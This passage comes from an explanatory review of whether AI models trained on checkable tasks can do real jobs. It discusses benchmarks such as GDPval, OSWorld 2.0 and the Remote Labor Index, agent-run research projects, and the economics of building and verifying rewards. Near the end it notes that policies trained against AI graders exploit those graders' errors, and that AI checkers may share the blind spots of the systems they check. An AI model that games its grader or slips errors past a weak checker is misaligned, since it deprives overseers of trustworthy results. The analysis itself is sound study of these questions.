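| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

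Training on mathematics problems with an answer key improved conversation a great deal. On AlpacaEval 2 it produced 45% of the gain that conversation training did, and on Arena-Hard it produced 71%. The remaining gain seemed to require both a reward for the quality of the whole reply and practice on open-ended requests. Training on more checkable problems did not provide it. An existing model trained on 230,000 questions from many fields scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

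In the other direction, conversation training, which never used an answer key, improved scores on MATH-500 and programming about as much as mathematics training did. It fell behind mainly on the AIME. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's preferences.

This is some of the best evidence on tasks without an answer key, but it overstates how much a leading model would gain. The starting model had only been pretrained to continue text, so some of its improvement probably came from learning to give an orderly reply. The AI judge might also favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model, which would give the model trained on conversation an advantage. When Arena-Hard's scoring adjusted for length and formatting, that model still scored 77.0%, against 62.8% for the model trained on mathematics, so those two factors explain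 little of the gap.

The test also covers only qualities that a judge can see in a reply. Advice on whether to sue may read well and still be wrong, and no experiment of this kind tracks what happens to the client.

### Discovering the goal

In all these experiments, the model was told its task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead uses simple turn-based games without instructions. The system has to try actions to work out the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve every game, and the score depends partly on how few actions the system needs compared with them.

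When the foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the program that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The foundation uses this harness for every company's models, so this is the fair score to compare with earlier ones. On a different harness, with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the harness.

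These results are strong evidence that AI can pursue goals nobody has spelled out. A system that explores an unfamiliar game and works out how to win is doing part of what a new employee does in an office with no manual. The results are weaker evidence that this skill came from training on mathematics and code. The test games are not public, but a developer could build thousands of similar games and train on them, and the scores alone don't show whether anyone did.

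A game also has a goal for the player to find, chosen in advance by its designer, and the player learns that a guess was correct by reaching the next level. Where people's interests conflict, as with the bank and its customers, nobody has fixed an answer for a system to find. Mistakes in the games also do little harm, so a system can learn what a button does by pressing it. A lawyer can't learn a judge's views in the same way, by filing a series of hopeless cases.

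### Does every field need its own practice?

Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they practise, and that they cannot practise most work inside a data centre. Much of what people have written about work describes it without recording how anyone did it. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes (Github is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a stage of start-up fundraising). He compares training on descriptions of work to learning chess from commentary instead of games. A model can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion without being able to play it well.

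He also cites the behaviour of AI companies as evidence. They pay for training environments one skill at a time, and an engineer may spend a week on one that fixes a single weakness. He argues that if skills learned through RL carried over widely, the companies wouldn't need to work this way and would have shown convincing examples by now.

Reed doubts that a simulated market could supply the missing practice, because nobody knows what real customers will want from a new product until someone offers it to them.

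The cross-field experiments support part of this argument. The model needed practice in logic and tables to improve at them, and its conversation improved most when it practised conversation. But mathematics training also improved programming and conversation, so a model doesn't always need practice in a field to get better at it. Companies may also buy specialised environments for the last few points of reliability, even if general training already provides most of it.

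Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that trained networks generalise poorly, but argues that learning algorithms can carry over to new domains. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same algorithm, AlphaZero, can train networks to play either game. The transformer, a network design developed for text, also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters but is also good enough for physics. Forethought expects AI systems that have taken over AI research to find an algorithm that learns from as little experience as a person needs. They could develop it on digital tasks and check that it also worked on other kinds of tasks.

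Such a system would still need experience of each job, but much less of it. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share their data because it often gives them an advantage over competitors, but Forethought expects many to agree if the resulting system works only for them. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid progress in AI research that it predicts.

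That forecast depends on AI research becoming automated and then speeding up sharply, and Forethought concedes that poor generalisation could significantly delay the automation. The comparison with evolution also offers limited reassurance, because human learning shows that an efficient general algorithm is possible, but not that AI systems will find one soon. Even people spend years practising before others trust them as surgeons or judges.

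The two sides disagree mainly about how much of a field's own data a system needs. Reed thinks collecting it will take a long and expensive period of real use, while Forethought thinks a few months could be enough. The answer probably depends on how soon people can tell whether the work was done well. Four months of recordings from 1,000 payroll clerks would include thousands of completed pay runs and the errors employees later reported. Four months of recordings from 1,000 chief executives would also add up to 300 years of experience, but would not show any five-year strategy from beginning to end.

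## How much of a real job can these systems finish?

An employer cares less about where a system's skill came from than about whether the work comes back finished. Most benchmarks can't answer that, because their tasks are short and come with complete instructions. Several research groups have therefore built tests that are closer to paid work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations for OpenAI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished projects from freelancers and had AI agents attempt the same commissions. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators set agents to work on a simulated office computer. Entire research projects were the material for Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

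| Test | Who grades | What the system receives | Typical human time | Best result at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in the same occupation, who see unlabelled work | Full instructions and reference files | 5 hours | 47.6% of work at least as good as the expert's |
| Remote Labor Index | Three trained evaluators, by majority | The brief and input files | 11.5 hours | 2.5% of projects acceptable |
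| OSWorld 2.0 | Mostly programs, with an AI model deciding about 12% of the score | A goal, with details scattered over files, emails and websites | 1.6 hours | 20.6% of tasks entirely right |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Researchers who had already studied the question | A research question and some background | Months | Neither of two papers accepted |

The percentages can't be compared directly, because success means something different in each row. Newer systems would probably score higher, since the first two rows describe models from 2025, the other two describe Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic and its competitors have released stronger models since.

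### Office tasks with full instructions

The professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks had 14 years' experience on average and based the tasks on work they had done. Graders from the same occupation then ranked the human and AI versions, spending over an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest among the AI models, close to parity with the experts. When GPT-5 lost, a second set of experts most often judged its work usable but weaker. They rated roughly 29% of its losing entries bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that would have done harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis.

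These results depend on instructions that few employees receive. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried prompts that averaged 42% of the original length and left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test also excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. A score near 50% therefore measures performance on the part of a job that begins once somebody has written an exact assignment, and in many offices writing that assignment is a large part of the work.

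### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects, such as animations, product designs, floor plans and data analyses. The median project cost $200 and the most expensive cost more than $10,000. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job, and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991.

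Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they switched to overall verdicts. Their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

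Many of the failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. The failures included an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The freelance projects take longer, and many produce things an agent has to watch or walk through to check, such as a game or a building. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't verify such work or fix their mistakes. Missing context is unlikely to explain the gap, since both tests supply the instructions and files. Even the freelance test leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so a perfect score wouldn't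 mean AI could do all remote work.

### A computer that changes during the task

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must learn the rules from a guide, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and recover the employee's details from an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. The agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user, played by another AI model given a few set facts.

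Claude Opus 4.8 got 20.6% of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* entirely right. The test also gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints, about 27 per task, and the model earned 54.8% of that credit in the same run. It therefore averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't finish. On an older version of the test, whose tasks take a person about two minutes, the model scored 83.5%.

A later score of 72.6% is not directly comparable with the earlier 20.6%, because it counts partial credit and comes from a different model. A system with that average could have finished any share of the tasks from none to 72.6%. Partial scores can also depend on the set-up. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both partial credit and full completion, but its agent could run typed commands as well as click, and a different AI model played the user and helped with the grading.

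The agents usually failed because they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted without checking. They rarely failed at clicking or coding. These failures to keep track of the whole job were most harmful on long tasks. Two of the leading models finished 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison finished any that take more than 163 minutes.

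### Why long tasks fail

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a system gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

or 36%. To finish 90% of such tasks, the system would have to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

The OSWorld results show that the steps in a real job are not independent. Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of the tasks, but it would have completed fewer than one in ten million if it had passed each of 27 checkpoints with an independent chance of 54.8%. Successes evidently cluster, because a model that has understood an assignment tends to get most of it right.

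Clustering changes the 20-step example too. Suppose the system gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks, but only 91% on the other half. The average is still 95%, yet it now finishes 48% of tasks instead of 36%. But starting again helps less. If someone can recognise a successful result, a second attempt raises the figure to 62%. It would have reached 73% if every task had the same 48% chance of success, but most of the failures are now on tasks that the system handles badly.

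Mistakes also spread. An agent that misreads a receipt will put the wrong amount in the form, the summary and the email to the manager, but one that notices the mistake early can easily undo it. Suppose the system checks each of the 20 steps, catches 80% of its mistakes, never rejects good work, and retries once with the usual 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 79% of the time. If the system catches only 20% of its mistakes, the whole task succeeds 44% of the time.

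In the OSWorld runs, current agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. Simply telling agents to check their work can help. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

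The decline with length also appears outside benchmarks. In a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The company also estimated how much of each occupation Claude could perform, weighting tasks by success and importance. The share was large for database architects and for data entry keyers, who also top the RL Feasibility Index.

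### The cost of checking by people

When a system can't check its own work, a person has to, and that takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the expected time for an expert who lets a model try once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On the GDPval tasks, an expert working alone needed 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task, and its work had a 39% chance of being good enough. In the other 61% of cases, the expert had to do the task after reviewing the model's attempt. The expected total was therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Although GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, the expert finished only 1.12 times as fast with its help.

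With these review times, a model saves no time until its success rate passes about 28%. The older GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. Review also limits the gain from better models. Even if GPT-5's work had always been good enough, an expert who still spent 109 minutes reviewing it would have finished only about 3.6 times as fast as without the model.

Letting GPT-5 try again until it succeeds raises the estimated speed-up from 1.12 to 1.39. This calculation assumes that each attempt is equally likely to succeed. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the speed-up, because an expert would improve the instructions after seeing what went wrong. But a model is also more likely than average to fail a task it has already failed once. The estimates leave out the harm from rare disasters, which in medicine or finance could outweigh all the time saved.

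### Research projects

Kirgis and colleagues separated the engineering in a research project from the decisions about what to investigate. They took two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The papers were not online, so an agent could not look up the answers.

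Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People had to fix one fault in the software that ran the agents, but the agents did all the other engineering. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

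The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which one author called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

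Feedback did not fix the agents' papers. Each agent could ask AI tools to review its draft, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a reward for training better researchers. Their experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer they used was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

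Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and had their own preferred approach to the question. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different agent software, failed in much the same ways. Newer models may do better. The contrast with research towards scored targets is still informative. Agents have beaten people at that kind of research, and here the same kind of agent had all the technical skill it needed but no score by which to judge whether the project was going well.

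### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's own figures suggest much faster progress. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that the figure uses an Epoch AI scale running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", the second-highest level, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large pieces under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

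Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic measured this itself by examining internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The 26% figure is compatible with the rejection of the two papers. A supervisor at Anthropic can stop Claude when it pursues a bad idea, whereas nobody redirected the agents during their six days. Much of the 26% may also be engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* classes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs as engineering rather than research, and Kirgis and colleagues found agents fully capable of such work.

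In November, METR published an outside review based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on research and development, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes the report harder for others to check.

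We can't tell from the 26% alone how much faster the work goes. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. For the work to go twice as fast, AI would have to speed up the other 74% as well, or something else, such as more computing power, would have to help.

### More code than software

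The same arithmetic may explain why, in ordinary programming, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that downloads didn't rise to match. A study by He et al. also found increased activity, with pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at 2.09 times the baseline.

Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or 77% of what it was, so a team can release about 30% more. The other 64% of the original time goes on deciding what to build, reviewing changes, testing them together and dealing with users. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, so the calculation shows only that slow stages elsewhere could explain the gap.

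Other explanations fit the same totals. Programmers may be making more but smaller changes, or starting projects they never release. Some of the extra code may be poor, since METR showed maintainers AI changes that had passed tests, and they would have rejected about half. Pull requests are a particularly weak measure of finished work, because each one adds review work until a maintainer accepts or rejects it. To find the bottleneck, researchers would have to follow individual changes and record how long each one waits and what it waits for.

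Downloads haven't risen, which suggests another limit. Users have only so much time for new software, and faster programming doesn't give them more.

### The value of the work that remains

If AI takes over the coding or engineering in a job, workers are left with the other tasks. Autor and Thompson argue that the effect on workers' pay depends on whether the automated tasks were the harder or the easier part of the job.

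Their model assumes that a worker in an occupation has to do all of its remaining tasks, because splitting them up would be inefficient. Travellers can't fully delegate their expense claims, for example, because only they know what each expense was for. A job with four tasks that need expertise of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has an average of 5. If a machine takes over the easiest task, the average rises to 6. Fewer people can then do the job well, and they spend more of their time using scarce skills, so pay rises and employment falls. If the machine takes over the hardest task instead, the average falls to 4, more people qualify, and pay falls as they enter.

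Autor and Thompson use this to explain why bookkeepers' pay rose as their numbers fell, while inventory clerks' pay fell as their numbers rose. They tested the idea on 303 American occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and estimating the expertise each task required. Wages and employment moved as their model predicts. Separately, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, regardless of how much expertise those tasks required.

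The same AI system could therefore raise the value of one person's remaining work and lower another's. A senior researcher who hands the engineering to agents can spend more time choosing questions and judging results, which the agents did badly. A junior programmer whose main skill was writing code may be left with simpler tasks that many other people could do.

The historical evidence comes mostly from software that followed explicit rules and did not replace people's judgement. It also applies only if the remaining tasks still need a person from the same occupation. For example, researchers will be paid more for their judgement only while agents keep abandoning good ideas after five hours.

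## When is it worth building a reward for a task?

Even when a system could learn a task, teaching it may cost more than it saves. The RL Feasibility Index of Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leaves this question open. To answer it, a company has to compare a large cost at the start with a small saving each time the system does the task:

break-even number of tasks = fixed cost ÷ (human cost − running cost − checking cost)

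As an illustration, suppose an insurer pays $500,000 to build an environment and train a system in it to process claims. An employee costs $20 per claim, while the system costs $2 to run and having a person check its work costs $8. The system saves $10 per claim, so the insurer recovers its money after 50,000 claims. If checking costs $18 instead, the system saves nothing and the insurer never recovers its money.

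This assumes that all the system's work is usable. If an employee has to redo the claims it gets wrong, the saving per claim is $20 times the success rate, minus the $10 for running and checking. At an 80% success rate the saving falls to $6 and the insurer needs about 83,000 claims to break even, while at 50% there is no saving.

The insurer could check only one claim in four, which would cut the average cost of checking from $8 to $2 per claim. If 2% of the system's decisions are wrong and a check always finds the mistake, the insurer will miss mistakes in 1.5% of claims. Checking fewer claims then saves money only if a missed mistake costs less than $400 on average. Small overpayments might cost less than that, but wrongly refusing to pay for an operation probably doesn't.

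Comparing costs one step at a time can also mislead. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps and show that giving AI a step that people do better can lower the total cost. Suppose a job has three steps, each of which costs $5 if an employee does it. AI can do the first and last for $1 each but needs $6 for the middle one, and checking each unbroken run of AI steps costs $3. If the employee does the middle step, there are two runs to check and the job costs $13. If AI does all three steps, there is one run to check and the job costs $11. The gain disappears if the longer run takes much longer to check.

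### What environments cost

Barber and Denain also collected prices. A replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, according to a report they cite from the research firm SemiAnalysis. One interviewee put a good replica of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging program, at around $300,000. Each training task usually adds $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. One such environment may support hundreds of tasks.

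A $300,000 website replica with 200 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $500,000 before any training. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that AI companies spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL, which would add $480,000 for 200 tasks. Barber and Denain infer that a cheap, faulty task may waste far more in computing than it saves in price. Mechanize benefits if customers believe this, but an AI researcher also told Barber and Denain that many website replicas are too buggy to be useful.

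Contracts for environments often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Exclusive contracts, which keep competitors from training on the same material, cost roughly four to five times as much. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Even that would be small compared with spending on computing, which forecasts put at about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026. These prices date from early 2026 or before, and the market is changing quickly.

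Generating environments automatically can be far cheaper. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), machine-made environments for software tasks, the most expensive kind, cost about $11.80 each. At such prices, adding environments was a better use of a larger budget than adding tasks or attempts, but this would no longer hold if an environment cost more than about $40. A company paying $20,000 for each replica therefore can't assume that buying more of them is the best use of its money.

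Writing a reward can cost almost nothing. *R^2E* (2026) describes a language model that writes and revises rewards for simulated robots. Using the model cost no more than 0.74 yuan (about 10 US cents), even for the most intricate task, while training the robot's policy usually cost several orders of magnitude more. But the researchers had simulators, which don't exist ready-made for most office jobs, and a robot's movements are easy to measure.

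If automatic generation cut the insurer's fixed cost from $500,000 to $5,000, the insurer would break even after 500 claims if checking cost $8 per claim, but would still never break even if it cost $18. As environments get cheaper, more of these investments will therefore depend on the cost of checking.

### Spreading the cost

The fixed cost matters most to organisations that do a task rarely. An insurer with 500,000 claims a year would reach 50,000 in five weeks, but one with 5,000 a year would need ten years, and its policies and software would have changed by then.

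Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, build this into a general theory of automation. In simpler models, a firm uses a machine whenever the machine does the task more cheaply than a worker. In their theory, the firm must also pay to train or adapt the AI for each task, so whether AI is cheaper depends on how much of the task the firm does. Two firms facing the same wages and technology can therefore make opposite choices. The effect of cheaper AI on employment depends on how many tasks are close to breaking even, so the same price cut may displace many workers in one industry and hardly any in another.

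The March 2026 draft of *AI and Scale* applies the theory to computer vision. It estimates how a vision model's performance improves with extra training, and uses language models to rate how complex each visual task is and how much error it can tolerate. A task that tolerates few mistakes needs more training, which raises the fixed cost of automating it. For example, if error is proportional to the amount of training raised to the power −0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as much training. A firm that needs the lower error rate might then need ten times as much work of that kind to justify the cost.

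The researchers fitted the model to American firms' use of computer vision in 2023, so their estimates don't give the cost of RL for language models. The task ratings also came from language models. But the argument about scale doesn't depend on the training method.

Firms that lack scale can buy from a supplier. If 50 insurers each handle 5,000 claims a year, a supplier that serves them all reaches 50,000 claims in about ten weeks. This works only if the system can handle 50 sets of rules and 50 kinds of software. The transfer experiments suggest that it may learn some skills once but need separate training for others, and each further adaptation adds a fixed cost.

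### Work that produces its own training data

Companies may not have to buy all their training material, because ordinary work leaves records. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model what happens to a whole economy when every completed task adds to the data on that task. More data makes machines more productive at it, which eventually makes them the cheaper way to do it. The machines then produce more data as they work. In the simplest version, where data on one task doesn't help with any other,

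machine productivity = f × D^η

D is the accumulated data on the task, and f is how useful that data is. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the returns to data diminish. If η is 0.2, doubling the data raises the machines' productivity by 15%, and ten times as much data raises it by 58%. A worker's productivity stays constant. Machines take over the task when their rental cost per unit of output falls to the worker's wage per unit of output.

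Whether machines eventually take over nearly everything depends on how easily the economy can replace one task with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 5, a 1% fall in one task's relative price raises the relative amount of it that people use by 5%. Farboodi and colleagues prove that machines eventually do practically all tasks if

σ ≤ 1 ÷ η

With η at 0.2, the limit is 5. The result is easiest to understand when σ is low, meaning that one task is a poor substitute for another. A hospital can't make up for a shortage of nurses by doing more scans, so nursing stays valuable and people keep doing a lot of it. In the model, the data from their work slowly trains machines to replace them, and their wages eventually stop growing.

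When σ is above the limit, the economy can use more of whatever machines do best. Machines then concentrate on tasks with plenty of data, which produces still more data on those tasks. If tasks also differ enough in how useful their data is, automation is never complete. Wages then grow indefinitely, because people keep a fixed share of the work while machines make the economy richer. This is surprising, because one might expect workers to be safest when machines can't easily make up for the tasks workers do.

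Even complete automation has a slow end. When σ is below the limit, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to

t^(−η ÷ (1 − η))

where t is time. With η at 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, so halving the share takes 16 times as long. If people were still doing 10% of tasks after ten years, they would be doing 5% after about 160. In one simulation, automation moved quickly until machines did about 95% of tasks and then slowed. People keep the remaining tasks even though machines could do them, because the machines are worth more elsewhere.

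That slow tail depends heavily on a fixed supply of machines and computing. In a simplified version where all tasks are alike, Farboodi and colleagues let the economy invest in more of both. Machines then take over every task within a finite time, and output becomes infinite. Infinite output isn't a realistic forecast, but AI companies are adding computing fast, so the tail may be shorter than the formula implies.

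#### A fast core and a slow periphery

In a second version of the model, data on one task can help with others. If every task can benefit from data on every other, directly or through a chain of related tasks, automation eventually becomes nearly complete whatever the value of σ, though it may take a long time to reach some kinds of work.

Farboodi and colleagues illustrate this with a core of closely related tasks, such as software and coding, and a periphery that contains the rest of the economy. Core tasks start with more data and help each other a great deal, but they help the periphery only a little. Machines first take over the core. They move into the periphery only when their productivity there reaches a threshold, which is proportional to

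(productivity in the core)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

If σ is 2 and machines become four times as productive in the core, the threshold for the periphery doubles. A company with limited computing power earns more by writing extra software than by automating, say, the work of a care home. Faster progress in the core can therefore delay automation elsewhere. If σ is below 1, the economy needs the two kinds of work in roughly fixed proportions, so the exponent is negative and progress in the core lowers the threshold.

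This pattern resembles the rapid progress in mathematics and code and the slower progress in other work. The resemblance does not test the model, because scarce data is only one possible cause of the difference. Another is that code is easier to check.

The model includes checking only indirectly. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that f could be higher for tasks that people can verify easily, since each completed task then provides more useful data. But in the model f never changes, and every task provides some useful data. If nobody can tell good advice from bad, a system trained on a million records of advice might learn only what advice usually sounds like. Farboodi and colleagues also concede that AI can't yet do some tasks at all, so companies have to pay experts to create the first data. They expect this problem to be temporary.

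Companies also don't share data as freely as the model assumes. In a version of the model with two groups of tasks and no workers, Farboodi and colleagues find that firms gather too little data on data-poor tasks when σ is below the limit, because each firm ignores the benefit to everyone else. AI companies pay extra for exclusive environments, which shows that they try to keep such benefits for themselves. Exclusivity gives them a reason to invest, but it may also lead several companies to pay to build the same environment.

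### The cost of checking

A claims department may have excellent records and a cheap environment and still need people to check the results. Catalini and colleagues make this the central problem of their model. They give each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

cost to automate = complexity ÷ (computing × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ expert's experience

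A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a start-up was a mistake. The wait is a drawback even if the investor spends only an hour on the decision, because somebody remains responsible for it until the result is known. Experience helps experts judge sooner, but also raises their wages. If someone with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time and charges eight times as much per hour, the check costs twice as much.

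Catalini and colleagues then define two shares. Agent measurability is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than the human wage. Human measurability is the share that people can check for less than the checking budget, the most anyone is willing to pay for safety. These two cost limits divide tasks into four zones. The example tasks below are rough judgements.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
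|---|---|---|
| **AI does it for less than a person** | Safe industrial zone: calculating payroll | Runaway risk zone: recommending start-ups to invest in |
| **AI costs more than a person** | Human artisan zone: clearing a blocked drain in an old house | Pure tacit zone: coaching a new manager over several years |

The difference between the two shares can understate the risk. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%. The difference is only 10 percentage points, but if 30% of tasks are in both groups, another 30% are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the tasks in the runaway risk zone as the source of danger.

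They expect this zone to grow because computing can expand without an obvious limit, while experts need years to learn. AI may also take over the routine work that juniors used to learn from. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend practising. If automation removed half of that practice and nothing replaced it, experience would eventually halve, and each check would cost twice as much at the same wage. Realistic simulations could replace some of the lost practice.

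Much of this follows from how they set up the model. They assume that the cost of automating every task falls towards zero as computing grows, so AI eventually becomes cheaper than people at everything. They have not estimated the model's costs from data, so it can't show how many of today's tasks are in each zone or how fast they are moving. The model is most useful for separating two questions that people often confuse: whether AI can produce the work cheaply, and whether anyone can afford to check that it is good.

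#### Using AI to check AI

AI might lower both costs. It can write tests, find the page that supports a claim, or produce a formal proof that a simple program can check. If the insurer replaced its $18 human check with a $1 AI check, the saving on each claim would rise from nothing to $17.

Catalini and colleagues reply that the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. They call such checks a "tempting shortcut" in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its*, Murray's MIT business school summary of their work. Suppose a system gets 10% of claims wrong. An independent checker that misses 10% of those errors leaves errors in 1% of all claims. A checker trained on similar text might miss 60% of them and leave errors in 6% of all claims. The company would see every claim checked in both cases.

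Those extra mistakes can cost more than the check saves. At $400 each, another five mistakes per hundred claims would cost an average of $20 per claim, leaving the insurer $3 per claim worse off, before counting the cost of redoing rejected claims. If customers bore four-fifths of the loss, however, the insurer would bear only $4 and come out $13 ahead. Catalini and colleagues want stricter liability and compulsory insurance so that companies pay for the harm they cause and have a reason to check more.

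AI graders make errors when a policy trains against them, which supports part of this reply. But the paper assumes a large penalty for shared errors without measuring it, and the penalty must vary with the kind of check, since a proof checker doesn't share a language model's misconceptions. Catalini and colleagues themselves count proofs among the easily verified tasks and recommend tools that help people find mistakes faster. Their objection is therefore strongest when one model's approval replaces a person's judgement and weakest when AI produces evidence that a person or a simple program can confirm. A company could measure the problem by having people recheck a random sample of the work its AI checker approved.

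They also recommend cryptographic records of who or what produced a piece of work, and suggest that cryptocurrency systems are the easiest way to provide them. Catalini co-founded the payments company Lightspark and helped create the digital currency Diem, so this recommendation is related to his business interests. The argument for measuring the cost of checking doesn't depend on this recommendation.

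### Acemoglu's forecast and what came after

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used a similar distinction to forecast AI's effect on the American economy. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* separates easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between actions and results, from hard-to-learn tasks, where success depends on context and has no objective measure. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn in this sense. An AI system can imitate what doctors usually do, but the records may not show which diagnoses were right.

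He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on each:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

This figure is the predicted rise over the whole decade in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Allowing for smaller savings on hard-to-learn tasks reduced it to 0.53%. That is roughly what would result if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard to learn and each saved a quarter as much as an easy one.

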